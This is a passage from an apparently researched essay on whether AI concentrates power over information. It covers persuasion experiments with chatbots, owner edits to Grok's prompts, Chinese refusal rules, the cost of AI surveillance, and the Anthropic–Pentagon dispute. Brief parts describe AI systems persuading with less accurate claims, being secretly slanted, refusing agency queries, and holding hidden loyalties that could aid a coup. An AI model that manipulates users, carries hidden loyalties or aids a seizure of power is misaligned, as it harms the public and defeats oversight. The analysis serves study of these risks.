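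News is still a small part of this. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Digital News Report, puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10 per cent, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Use was 17 per cent in the youngest age group and 5 per cent in the oldest, and only 1 per cent of all respondents called AI their main source of news. The report found no growth in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. The later survey found growth from 6 to 9 per cent across six countries, including the United States, Britain and France. Its figure for the United States was 12 per cent, comparable to CNN's online reach. The surveys differ in timing and method, so comparing their figures does not reliably show a trend.

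Since all chatbots together reach a tenth of people with news, their combined share of attention cannot exceed 10 per cent. If each user also follows four other sources, it is about 2 per cent. But "news" is a narrow category. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit is not looking for news, but the answer may well affect what they think of landlords or the law. Simon reports that 38 per cent of people used AI to get some kind of information in the previous week, up from 11 per cent in 2024.

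Some of this use replaces older channels. Among people who use generative AI, those who say they now search less outnumber those who search more by 13 percentage points. The equivalent gap for news websites is only 3 points, but publishers also lose visits when people stop clicking on search results. According to The Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* (2026), the analytics firm Chartbeat found that visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33 per cent in the year to November 2025. Nobody has established how much of the fall AI answers caused.

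### How a chatbot differs from a newspaper or a feed

Suppose a voter wants to know whether a rent cap would make flats cheaper. A newspaper prints the same article for every reader. A feed chooses among posts that other people wrote, and a search engine lists ten pages, some of which probably disagree. A chatbot composes one answer, which it can fit to the voter's wording and, if it keeps a memory, to what they asked last month. Studies it leaves out do not appear further down the page, as they might in search results. If the voter objects that rents rose in the next town after a cap, the chatbot can respond, and the company has a record of which argument failed.

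Burtell and Woodside (2023) add in *Artificial Influence* that an AI system can draft many replies and send the one most likely to persuade, and that it never tires. A politician with a team of speechwriters can also choose the most persuasive of many drafts, but not for each voter separately.

People also use chatbots to judge other sources. Among those who use them for news, 42 per cent ask follow-up questions and 33 per cent ask whether a source is reliable, the Reuters Institute found. In 27 markets only 4 per cent of respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original report, against 19 per cent from search. That sounds like a captive audience, but only 9 per cent in those markets used chatbots for news at all, so more than two-fifths of the users claim to click through regularly. (People may exaggerate how often they check.)

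A company with a popular chatbot selects what goes into a text, produces it, delivers it and observes the response, for each reader separately and in dozens of countries at once. Neither the medieval Church nor the Soviet state could do this for individual readers. There is therefore a good case that chatbot companies meet criterion 3, joint control of functions once held separately. The case is weaker for news, because reporters who don't work for these companies still gather most of the facts.

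### What radio and television did to votes

Whether this control moves beliefs is a separate matter, and economists have studied it most thoroughly for older media. They make results comparable with a *persuasion rate*, the share of people who received a message and changed what they did because of it, among those who would not have done it anyway:

f = (y₁ − y₀) / [(e₁ − e₀)(1 − b)]

Here y₁ and y₀ are the shares of people who vote for the promoted side in places with and without the medium, e₁ and e₀ are the shares exposed to it, and b is the share who would have voted for that side without any message. If a new channel raises exposure from 10 to 35 per cent and a party's vote from 40 to 43 per cent, then with b taken as 40 per cent, f is 3/(25 × 0.6), or 20 per cent. f is Dahl's M calculated only for people who would not have voted for that side without a message.

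Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan used this approach in "The Fox News Effect" (2007). Fox News began in 1996, and by 2000 about a fifth of the 9,256 American towns in their data had it on cable. Whether a town had the channel depended largely on which cable company served it. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox than in towns without it. That implies a persuasion rate of 3 to 28 per cent, depending on how the audience is measured. The effect was small nationally, but it could have mattered in Florida, where George W. Bush won the presidency by 537 votes.

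"Media and Political Persuasion" (2011), by Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, found a much larger effect in the Russian parliamentary election of 1999. NTV was then the only national television channel independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. Reception depended mainly on where the Soviet Union had built transmitters for an educational channel. After allowing for other differences between places, the paper found that NTV's availability cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised that of the main opposition parties by 6.3. State-controlled Gazprom took over NTV in 2001.

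Fox was one of many news sources available to its viewers, whereas NTV was the only channel of its kind. The difference between the two results fits the idea that a source matters more where people have fewer alternatives. Two cases cannot prove this, because Russian voters in 1999 also had weaker party loyalties, which could explain the difference, as many of the parties were only months old.

Germany comes closest to a test of what happens when control of broadcasting changes hands. Maja Adena and colleagues, in "Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" (2015), predicted each district's radio reception from the position and power of transmitters and the terrain between them and the district. From 1929 the Weimar government broadcast political news that favoured it, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was good. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took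 over broadcasting. In the election five weeks later, districts with good reception swung further towards the Nazis than those with poor reception. The transmitters were the same, so lasting differences between districts are unlikely to explain the reversal, although the violence of that campaign may have affected some places more than others.

But the same study found that later antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had long been strong, and backfired in places with little such history.

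Experiments on social feeds disagree about whether algorithms change political attitudes. In late 2020, researchers working with Meta recruited more than 40,000 consenting Facebook and Instagram users and randomly switched some of them to a chronological feed for three months, while the rest kept the standard algorithmic feed. The switch changed what people saw, but Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) detected no effect on their political attitudes. Critics later pointed out that Meta had also changed its standard algorithm around the election, which may have blurred the comparison. In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became somewhat more conservative on several issues, but those who switched the other way did not become less conservative.

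### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

The largest experiments on chatbots come from a group linked to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with a language model instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the effect is the difference from a control group that had no such conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people by 11.8 points on average. For the models that were also compared with a fixed 200-word message, conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive.

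Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points, less than is commonly feared. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that an earlier study by Sandra Matz and colleagues found larger gains from matching messages to people's psychological profiles, so the matter is not settled. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence helped most, raising its effect by 27 per cent over a plain instruction to persuade. It also made some models less truthful. The share of accurate claims from that version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

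These results suggest that persuasion won't belong only to whoever has the most compute. Ten times as much training compute was associated with only 1.59 more points of persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently. When Hackenburg and colleagues added a system that picked the most promising of a dozen draft replies, a small free model that can run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A minor campaign can therefore obtain a persuasive model. Finding millions of people willing to talk to it is much harder, and the owners of the popular chatbots already have that audience.

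A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with expert human persuaders. The experts included 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The others were professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament. Participants typed to a partner without being told whether it was human, and a control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

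| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters then spent about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results. The AI lost its lead when it had to write at human speed, sending messages of about 50 words after a wait of a minute and a half. Under those limits, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed, so its advantage seems to come more from volume than from eloquence.

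Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants, in a follow-up they had not registered in advance. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero, and neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The 2025 experiments had found 36 to 42 per cent of the effect left after one month. If the two sets of experiments are comparable, the fading must slow down after the first weeks, because at that rate almost nothing would have been left after ten months.

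Early chatbots were not clearly more persuasive than advertising. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested Claude models against a long advocacy video and short campaign advertisements. They found that the chatbots and the human messages were about equally persuasive immediately, and that the chatbots and the long video remained so after five weeks. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements on two issues. It also found larger effects when the models argued for the Democratic position than for the Republican one.

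Opinions of well-known politicians are harder to move than opinions of policies. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments before elections in three countries. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, where the candidates were less familiar, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

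### When owners and states change the answers

All these experiments instructed the model to persuade. An owner can do the same through the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. Incidents with xAI's chatbot Grok show how quickly such changes take effect. In February 2025 users who looked at Grok's displayed reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI withdrew the instruction and blamed an employee. On 14 May Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and began publishing its prompts.

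In July, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days, Grok posted praise of Hitler. The company deleted posts the same evening and later blamed a faulty update that was active for 16 hours. Around the same time, users found that the newest version often searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions.

Smaller changes attracted less notice. That same month Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk promised on X to fix the answer. The next day's version named low birth rates. The *New York Times* put political survey questions to successive versions of Grok and found that by 11 July its answers to more than half of them had moved to the right. The newspaper published this in September, about two months later. A user who asked one question a week would have had nothing to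 compare the answer with.

The known cases are only the ones somebody noticed, so nobody can say how common unnoticed cases are. The persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt that users would notice them. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were false and how much the participant thought the partner had made things up.

China openly regulates the answers AI services give. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion. To test compliance, a 2024 technical standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of them. It must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of harmless questions, which prevents companies from blocking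 everything political out of caution.

When the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 became popular abroad in January 2025, foreign users found within days that it would not discuss the Tiananmen killings of 1989. DeepSeek had released the model for anyone to modify, and in February the American company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer such questions. Users in China had less chance to notice the refusals, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there and all the legal alternatives follow the same rules.

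The American government has so far acted as a customer. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology developers should not build in. The budget office issued guidance in December 2025. A supplier can meet much of the requirement by disclosing its prompts and evaluations, and the order does not cover what the same company sells to the public. But a developer that wants federal contracts might prefer to maintain one model instead of two, in which case a purchasing rule would change the answers everyone gets without any law on speech.

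### Why the laboratory results may not carry over

Participants in a paid experiment have agreed to argue about politics for 15 minutes, which few people do voluntarily. Chen and colleagues point out that voters must receive a message before they can accept it, and that campaigns spend much of their money getting voters to receive messages. They estimate that, with this cost included, a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for conventional methods, but would be much harder to expand.

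This is a strong objection to fears about campaigns and foreign agents, who must find an audience. It applies less to the owner of a chatbot, whose users seek it out. But most of those users want help with something other than politics, so the relevant question is how much a slight slant in an ordinary answer affects them. There is little evidence on this. Yujin Potter and colleagues (2024) had 935 American voters discuss the presidential candidates with models that had not been instructed to persuade. Immediately after the conversation, the Democratic candidate's lead among these voters had grown from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

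The size of the effect depends heavily on exposure and duration. By a rough calculation, if a tenth of an electorate had one conversation like those in the 2026 experiments, average agreement with a policy would be about 1.3 points higher immediately afterward and 0.2 points higher ten months later. The vote would probably move less. Nobody has tested whether people who use a chatbot every day would renew the effect before it fades or stop responding after the first few times.

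Most people also have other sources. In the nine-country survey, only about half of respondents used any generative AI that week, but the shares using ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude add up to 76 per cent. The average user therefore used at least 1.5 systems. If one leans left and another right, their effects may partly cancel. This is the best argument against expecting a large effect in countries with open markets, and the contrast between Fox and NTV supports it.

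But counting the systems overstates how independent they are. Copilot has relied mainly on OpenAI's models. Potter and colleagues found that all 18 models they tested preferred the Democratic candidate in a simulated vote, presumably because developers train them on similar text and refine them in similar ways. Rivals cannot offset a slant that they share, and a government could deliberately create one through its rules. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if two campaigns have equal access to the same AI, its supplier can still favour one by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

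### What would show an effect on a population

Researchers could apply the method of the Fox News study to AI answers, which companies often introduce in some places before others. If the companies' reasons have nothing to do with politics, researchers can compare how votes or opinions change in each place. For Grok, they could compare views before and after a given date instead. Researchers who had surveyed regular Grok users and users of other chatbots before July 2025 could have surveyed both groups again in the autumn. They would have needed to account for the X feed, which Grok's users also read and which might have moved their views in the same direction.

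Such a study would have to be large. Suppose answers on a 100-point scale typically vary by 25 points around the average, and the true effect is half a point. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 0.5²

or about 39,000 people. If researchers also know each person's earlier view, and it correlates at 0.9 with the later one, about 7,400 are enough. To count towards a break under criterion 4, the effect would also have to last and to exceed what older media achieved. A lasting shift of one point in votes would beat Fox in 2000 but would be far below NTV in 1999.

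The owners of distribution can run such tests far more easily than anyone else. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already voted, and withheld it from a small random group. Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) matched users to public voting records and estimated that the reminder brought out about 340,000 more voters, or 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population. A university survey of a few thousand people would have missed an effect of that size. OpenAI, with 1.2 billion weekly users, could test for a smaller effect, and outsiders would know about the test only if the company published it.

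## Checking whether those in control still depend on many people

A company that secretly tested slanted answers on millions of users would still need engineers to build the test and analysts to study the results, and any of them could tell a journalist about it. Criterion 5 (less need for cooperators) is about this dependence.

### The argument from cooperators

The argument has four steps:

1. Every earlier ruler or owner needed many people to gather, sort and use information.
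2. Those people could refuse, leak or bargain.
3. This limited what the ruler or owner could find out and do.
4. If machines do the work, the limit weakens.

There are many examples of the second step. *USA Today* reported that after the attacks of September 2001, the telephone company Qwest refused to give the US National Security Agency its customers' call records without a court order. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, disclosed that the company had let the agency copy internet traffic in San Francisco.

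In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors explain how supporters bargain. A ruler stays in power while he has the support of a *winning coalition* of W people, drawn from a *selectorate* of S people who have some say in choosing the leader. Suppose he needs 1,000 supporters out of a selectorate of 100,000 and can spend £10 million a year on them, or £10,000 each. If machines reduce the number he needs to 100, he can pay each of them the same amount and keep £9 million a year.

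The remaining supporters also have less reason to desert. Someone who joins a rival has roughly a W/S chance of a place in the rival's coalition, and if the rival also needs only 100 people, that chance falls from one in 100 to one in 1,000. But the theory treats supporters as interchangeable. The only engineer who knew how to run the ruler's machines could ask for much more than £10,000.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to seizures of power in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025). A coup has normally needed soldiers and officials to go along with it. AI systems that replaced them might obey whoever heads the institution, or have a hidden loyalty to the people who built them. Stead and Hobbs extend the argument to companies, whose leaders have had to keep the support of boards and senior executives.

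Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Governments and firms serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and spending. If each organisation replaces people because machines are cheaper, that reason to serve them weakens everywhere. 80,000 Hours concludes that strikes and uprisings would lose their force once machines did all economic and military work, whereas nineteenth-century employers needed labour that workers could withhold.

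The first three steps are weaker than they sound, because people who can refuse often don't. The Stasi's staff did their jobs for almost forty years. Some members of the party militia refused to turn out for the march of about 70,000 people through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, and the police did not use force against it. But the regime was already losing control by then. A few battalions have also occasionally seized a country in a coup by persuading other forces to stay out of it, as 80,000 Hours notes.

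The fourth step is a forecast that combines three claims: machines can do the work, whoever holds power controls the machines, and running them takes few people. The second claim is not obvious. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people may hesitate to use AI systems to seize power if they doubt the systems will obey, because the systems could turn on them.

### The cost of reading everyone's messages

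East Germany had an unusually large secret police. The historian Jens Gieseke counted about 91,000 full-time Stasi staff in 1989, and Helmut Müller-Enbergs put the number of informants at about 189,000. In a population of 16.4 million, that was one employee for every 180 people, or one for every 59 if informants are included.

Suppose a government wanted to read and listen to everything that the inhabitants of a country of that size write and say over the phone today. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

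- **Volume.** Each person has 30 minutes of calls a day and sends or receives 5,000 words of messages.
- **Access.** The government already has all of this in readable form.
- **Human work.** Staff listen in real time and read 250 words a minute. They work 1,700 hours a year for $10 an hour.
- **Conversion.** Callers speak 150 words a minute, and a word makes 1.4 tokens.
- **Machine work.** Software transcribes calls for 0.3 cents a minute. A model then reads everything and writes a note of 300 tokens per person per day.
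- **Model prices.** A small model costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written. A large one costs $5 and $25.

The machine prices are those OpenAI, Google and Anthropic listed in 2025. Prices for a given quality of model have tended to fall, so the cost today is probably lower.

Reading and listening to one person's communications takes 50 minutes a day, or about 304 hours a year. One employee could therefore cover between five and six people, and covering the whole country would require 2.9 million employees, 32 times as many as the Stasi had.

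| | Human staff | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per person per year | $3,040 | $33 | $60 |
| Whole country per year | $50 billion | $550 million | $980 million |

If the machine costs were ten times higher, the small model would still cost about a ninth as much as human staff. Messages between two inhabitants are counted twice, but this inflates all three columns equally. The assumption about access to messages matters more, because end-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use, hides the content of messages from the company that carries them. To read them, a government would have to break into the phones or force companies to change their products, and both need skilled people who might refuse.

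The table also covers only reading. Understanding is harder, because people joke, exaggerate and use private names. Suppose one person in 10,000 is doing what the government is looking for, and over a year the model flags 90 per cent of these people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. That gives about 1,500 correct names and 164,000 wrong ones. At ten hours per name, checking them all would take about 970 full-time investigators, far fewer than the 2.9 million readers. Linking official databases might reduce the errors. A government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people could skip the checks.

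Acting on the results depends most on people, because police officers still have to make arrests and guards have to run prisons. But some punishments need hardly anyone to carry them out. Chinese courts put people who ignore judgments on a blacklist that stops them from buying air and high-speed rail tickets. A government could suspend phone accounts in the same way, directly from a model's list.

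Models therefore weaken the old limit unevenly. They remove most of the work of reading, probably much of the sorting, but little of the physical force. Informants also learned things that no message contains, such as what a neighbour said in his kitchen, though phones and other devices with microphones could capture some of that.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps a government control its people comes from "AI-tocracy" (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They combined almost 3 million Chinese government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news-based data on more than 9,000 incidents of unrest. Local authorities bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

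Officials who expect unrest buy more cameras, which made it harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. The economists therefore looked at what happened in weather that makes people more likely to gather and protest. This weather led to less unrest in areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere. Firms with government contracts also went on to produce about 49 per cent more software, including products for commercial customers, so repression and innovation seem to have supported each other.

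Nobody controls the weather, but people chose where to make the earlier purchases, and areas with more cameras may also have had more police or stricter officials, which could explain part of the result. The main findings are also about unrest, not the size of the police, so they are evidence that AI makes a large security force more effective, but much weaker evidence that a government can manage with a small one.

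The technology also did not prevent protest altogether. In November 2022 people demonstrated against Covid restrictions in Shanghai, Beijing and other heavily monitored cities. Police later traced many of the protesters, but within weeks the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

### How much AI companies still need their staff

If machines were replacing the people whose cooperation those in control need, the change would probably show first inside the companies that make the machines. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average they said they used its model, Claude, in about 60 per cent of their work, but most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. They also estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude's help would not otherwise have happened, so some of Claude's work replaced nobody. These are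 employees' own estimates of how they use their employer's product, and models have improved considerably since.

Even if AI models do a large share of a company's work, its leaders may still depend on the remaining staff. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. They had this power because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs and OpenAI could not have continued without them. If models did nine-tenths of the research, the remaining staff might still be able to stop the company, but a leader would have to satisfy far fewer people.

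Staff have also stopped their employers from working for the state. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The Pentagon was still able to continue the programme, with Palantir, a data analysis company, as one of its main suppliers.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

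A government that buys AI instead of hiring analysts still depends on the seller, who can refuse to allow some uses, just as an official can refuse some orders. In 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) tried to stop a seller from setting such limits.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for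 autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree, threatening that otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with up to six months for the military to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk, yet the next day his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" on a contract.

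Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had misused a law about sabotage by adversaries. But National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* points out that the ruling does not oblige anyone to keep using Claude, so the government remained free to choose another supplier.

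The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it had declined to suspend the designation, citing an "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think this law required bad intent, only a reasonable fear by the department that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice.

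The courts also viewed the same incidents differently. The appeals court gave weight to two of them: Claude had turned down queries from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had described a possible operation as a breach of its terms. Lin noted that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also noted that before the ban, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to the operation.

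On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. News reports up to early December 2026 mentioned no decision, so the exclusion from the department's contracts still stood.

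Michael said on television on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader set of limits than the two restrictions in the court record. The same report cites CNBC as saying that the military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

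Refusing was expensive for Anthropic but did not ruin it. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports the company's claim that it lost billions of dollars in business. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market listing so far. A company with fewer other customers might have given in.

The outcome is mixed for criterion 5. The government did not force Anthropic to drop its two restrictions. But Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. One firm's refusal blocks a government only if the other capable firms also refuse, or if replacing the firm takes longer than the government can wait. There are only a few such firms, so a joint refusal would need few people to agree, but the government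 also has few to win over. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they signed it in a personal capacity.

A firm also has to refuse earlier than a soldier, who can refuse when he hears the order. In the California case, it was undisputed that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or alter or switch off a model after delivery, so it could only set terms in advance and trust the customer to keep them. Developers can train a model to decline certain requests, and it would still decline them after delivery. But the appeals court accepted the risk of such refusals as a reason to exclude a supplier. If its ruling stands, developers who want military contracts will have a reason to remove these refusals from their models.

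Supporters of the government object to this kind of check in principle. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington case, argues that a company can decline the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. This is a serious argument, but accepting it means that limits on war have to come from elsewhere, such as Congress, the courts or the soldiers themselves.

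### Reasons to expect continued dependence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to remain necessary for decades. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and adopting those products widely. The last stage is slow because organisations have to change their procedures, training and rules. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. They expect many jobs to turn into supervising AI, which would leave people in a position to stop it.

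Early evidence from Denmark fits this view. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to chatbots with official employment records. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours two years after the release of ChatGPT, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. The study covers only those two years, when models were weaker than today's.

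Hospitals are slow to adopt new tools because they answer for their mistakes. A security service that answers to nobody can accept a tool that is often wrong, so there is less reason to expect surveillance to spread slowly. Chinese authorities bought more facial recognition within three months of a protest.

AI also makes those in control depend on new people. A government that replaces ten thousand clerks with AI needs engineers, chip suppliers and a software company. In November 2026 Poland agreed to pay about $300 million over five years for Maven, Palantir's military software, which grew out of the programme Google had left. Poland's defence minister said the country would keep the servers, the data and "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* argues that this leaves open who updates the software and what Poland would do if it wanted to leave the deal in the third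 year.

AI companies also depend on their suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to rent computing capacity from xAI, now a subsidiary of SpaceX, even though SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". The agreements could cost Anthropic up to $120.5 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. Cancellation would also reduce SpaceX's revenue, 34.5 per cent of which came from one customer, reportedly Anthropic, in the third quarter of 2026.

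These suppliers can refuse, so rulers who rely on machines still depend on other people. But the suppliers are far fewer than the clerks, soldiers and informants, they are rich, and a ruler can negotiate with all of them in one room. In the terms of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, the coalition becomes smaller and each member harder to replace. Such members may be able to demand a lot from the ruler in return for their cooperation, but they have less reason than thousands of ordinary employees to demand anything for the public.

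Citizens and journalists can use AI too. In 2017 the journalist Peter Aldhous of BuzzFeed News trained an algorithm on the flight paths of known FBI and Homeland Security aircraft, then used it to search four months of public flight data for planes that flew in similar ways. It found surveillance aircraft that the public had not known about, including some that military contractors operated. The algorithm let one reporter do work that would once have taken many people, but he could do it only because the flight data was public. Governments and companies can give their models private messages, tax files and camera footage, which journalists can usually search only if an insider leaks them.

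## Checking whether the concentration can be undone

Employees can limit what a company does by refusing to cooperate or by leaking, but they seldom end its power over information. Parliaments, courts and inventors have ended such power in the past, and criterion 6 (resistance to the remedies that ended earlier concentrations) depends on whether they still can. The table measures time in years from the first serious attempt to end each concentration or from the arrival of the rival technology.

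| Concentration | How it ended | Years it took | What made it work |
|---|---|---|---|
| English press licensing | The law lapsed, 1695 | 2, from a contested renewal in 1693 | The law had an expiry date |
| British telegraph companies | Nationalisation, 1870 | 5, from a campaign by chambers of commerce | Parliament paid the owners well, and newspapers supported it |
| East India Company | The Crown took over its rule of India, 1858 | 85, from the first act regulating it | It needed Parliament to renew its charter, and a rebellion discredited it |
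| Standard Oil | Break-up by court order, 1911 | 5, from the lawsuit | It already consisted of separate companies |
| AT&T | Break-up under a settlement, 1984 | 10, from the lawsuit | Its local companies were separate, and rivals were ready to compete for long-distance calls |
| Western Union's telegraph | Displacement by the telephone | About 70, to the peak of American telegrams in 1945 | Long-distance calls became cheap |
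| ABC, CBS and NBC | Displacement by cable, then the internet | About 20, until they had less than half of evening viewing | Satellites carried new channels, and regulators relaxed limits on cable |

### Lapsed privileges and nationalisation

English press licensing was easy to end because the House of Commons only had to let the law lapse, which it did in 1695. Its stated reasons concerned the Stationers' monopoly, harm to trade and searches of people's houses more than free speech. Anyone could now legally set up a press, and new newspapers appeared in London within months. But the leading booksellers kept control of many of the most valuable texts for another 79 years by treating old titles as their permanent property, until the House of Lords rejected perpetual copyright in 1774.

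Today's owners of compute bought their chips and need no special privilege to keep them. The closest equivalent to such a privilege is a patent, which usually lasts about twenty years. But when ASML's lithography patents expire, rivals will still lack its suppliers and decades of experience.

Nationalisation moves power to a new holder without dispersing it. When Britain nationalised the telegraphs, the Post Office acquired a legal monopoly that the telegraph companies had never had. Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833, but the company still governed much of India with an army of over 200,000. After the rebellion of 1857, the British government took over the territory and the army, so Indians still had a ruler they had not elected.

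A government could still nationalise an AI company, but doing so would be extremely expensive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is worth more than $4.1 trillion, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*. That is more than half of what the US federal government spends in a year. A state that bought Google would also combine Google's computing capacity and search records with tax and health files, which would make the concentration worse under criterion 3 (joint control).

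### Break-ups and the two Google cases

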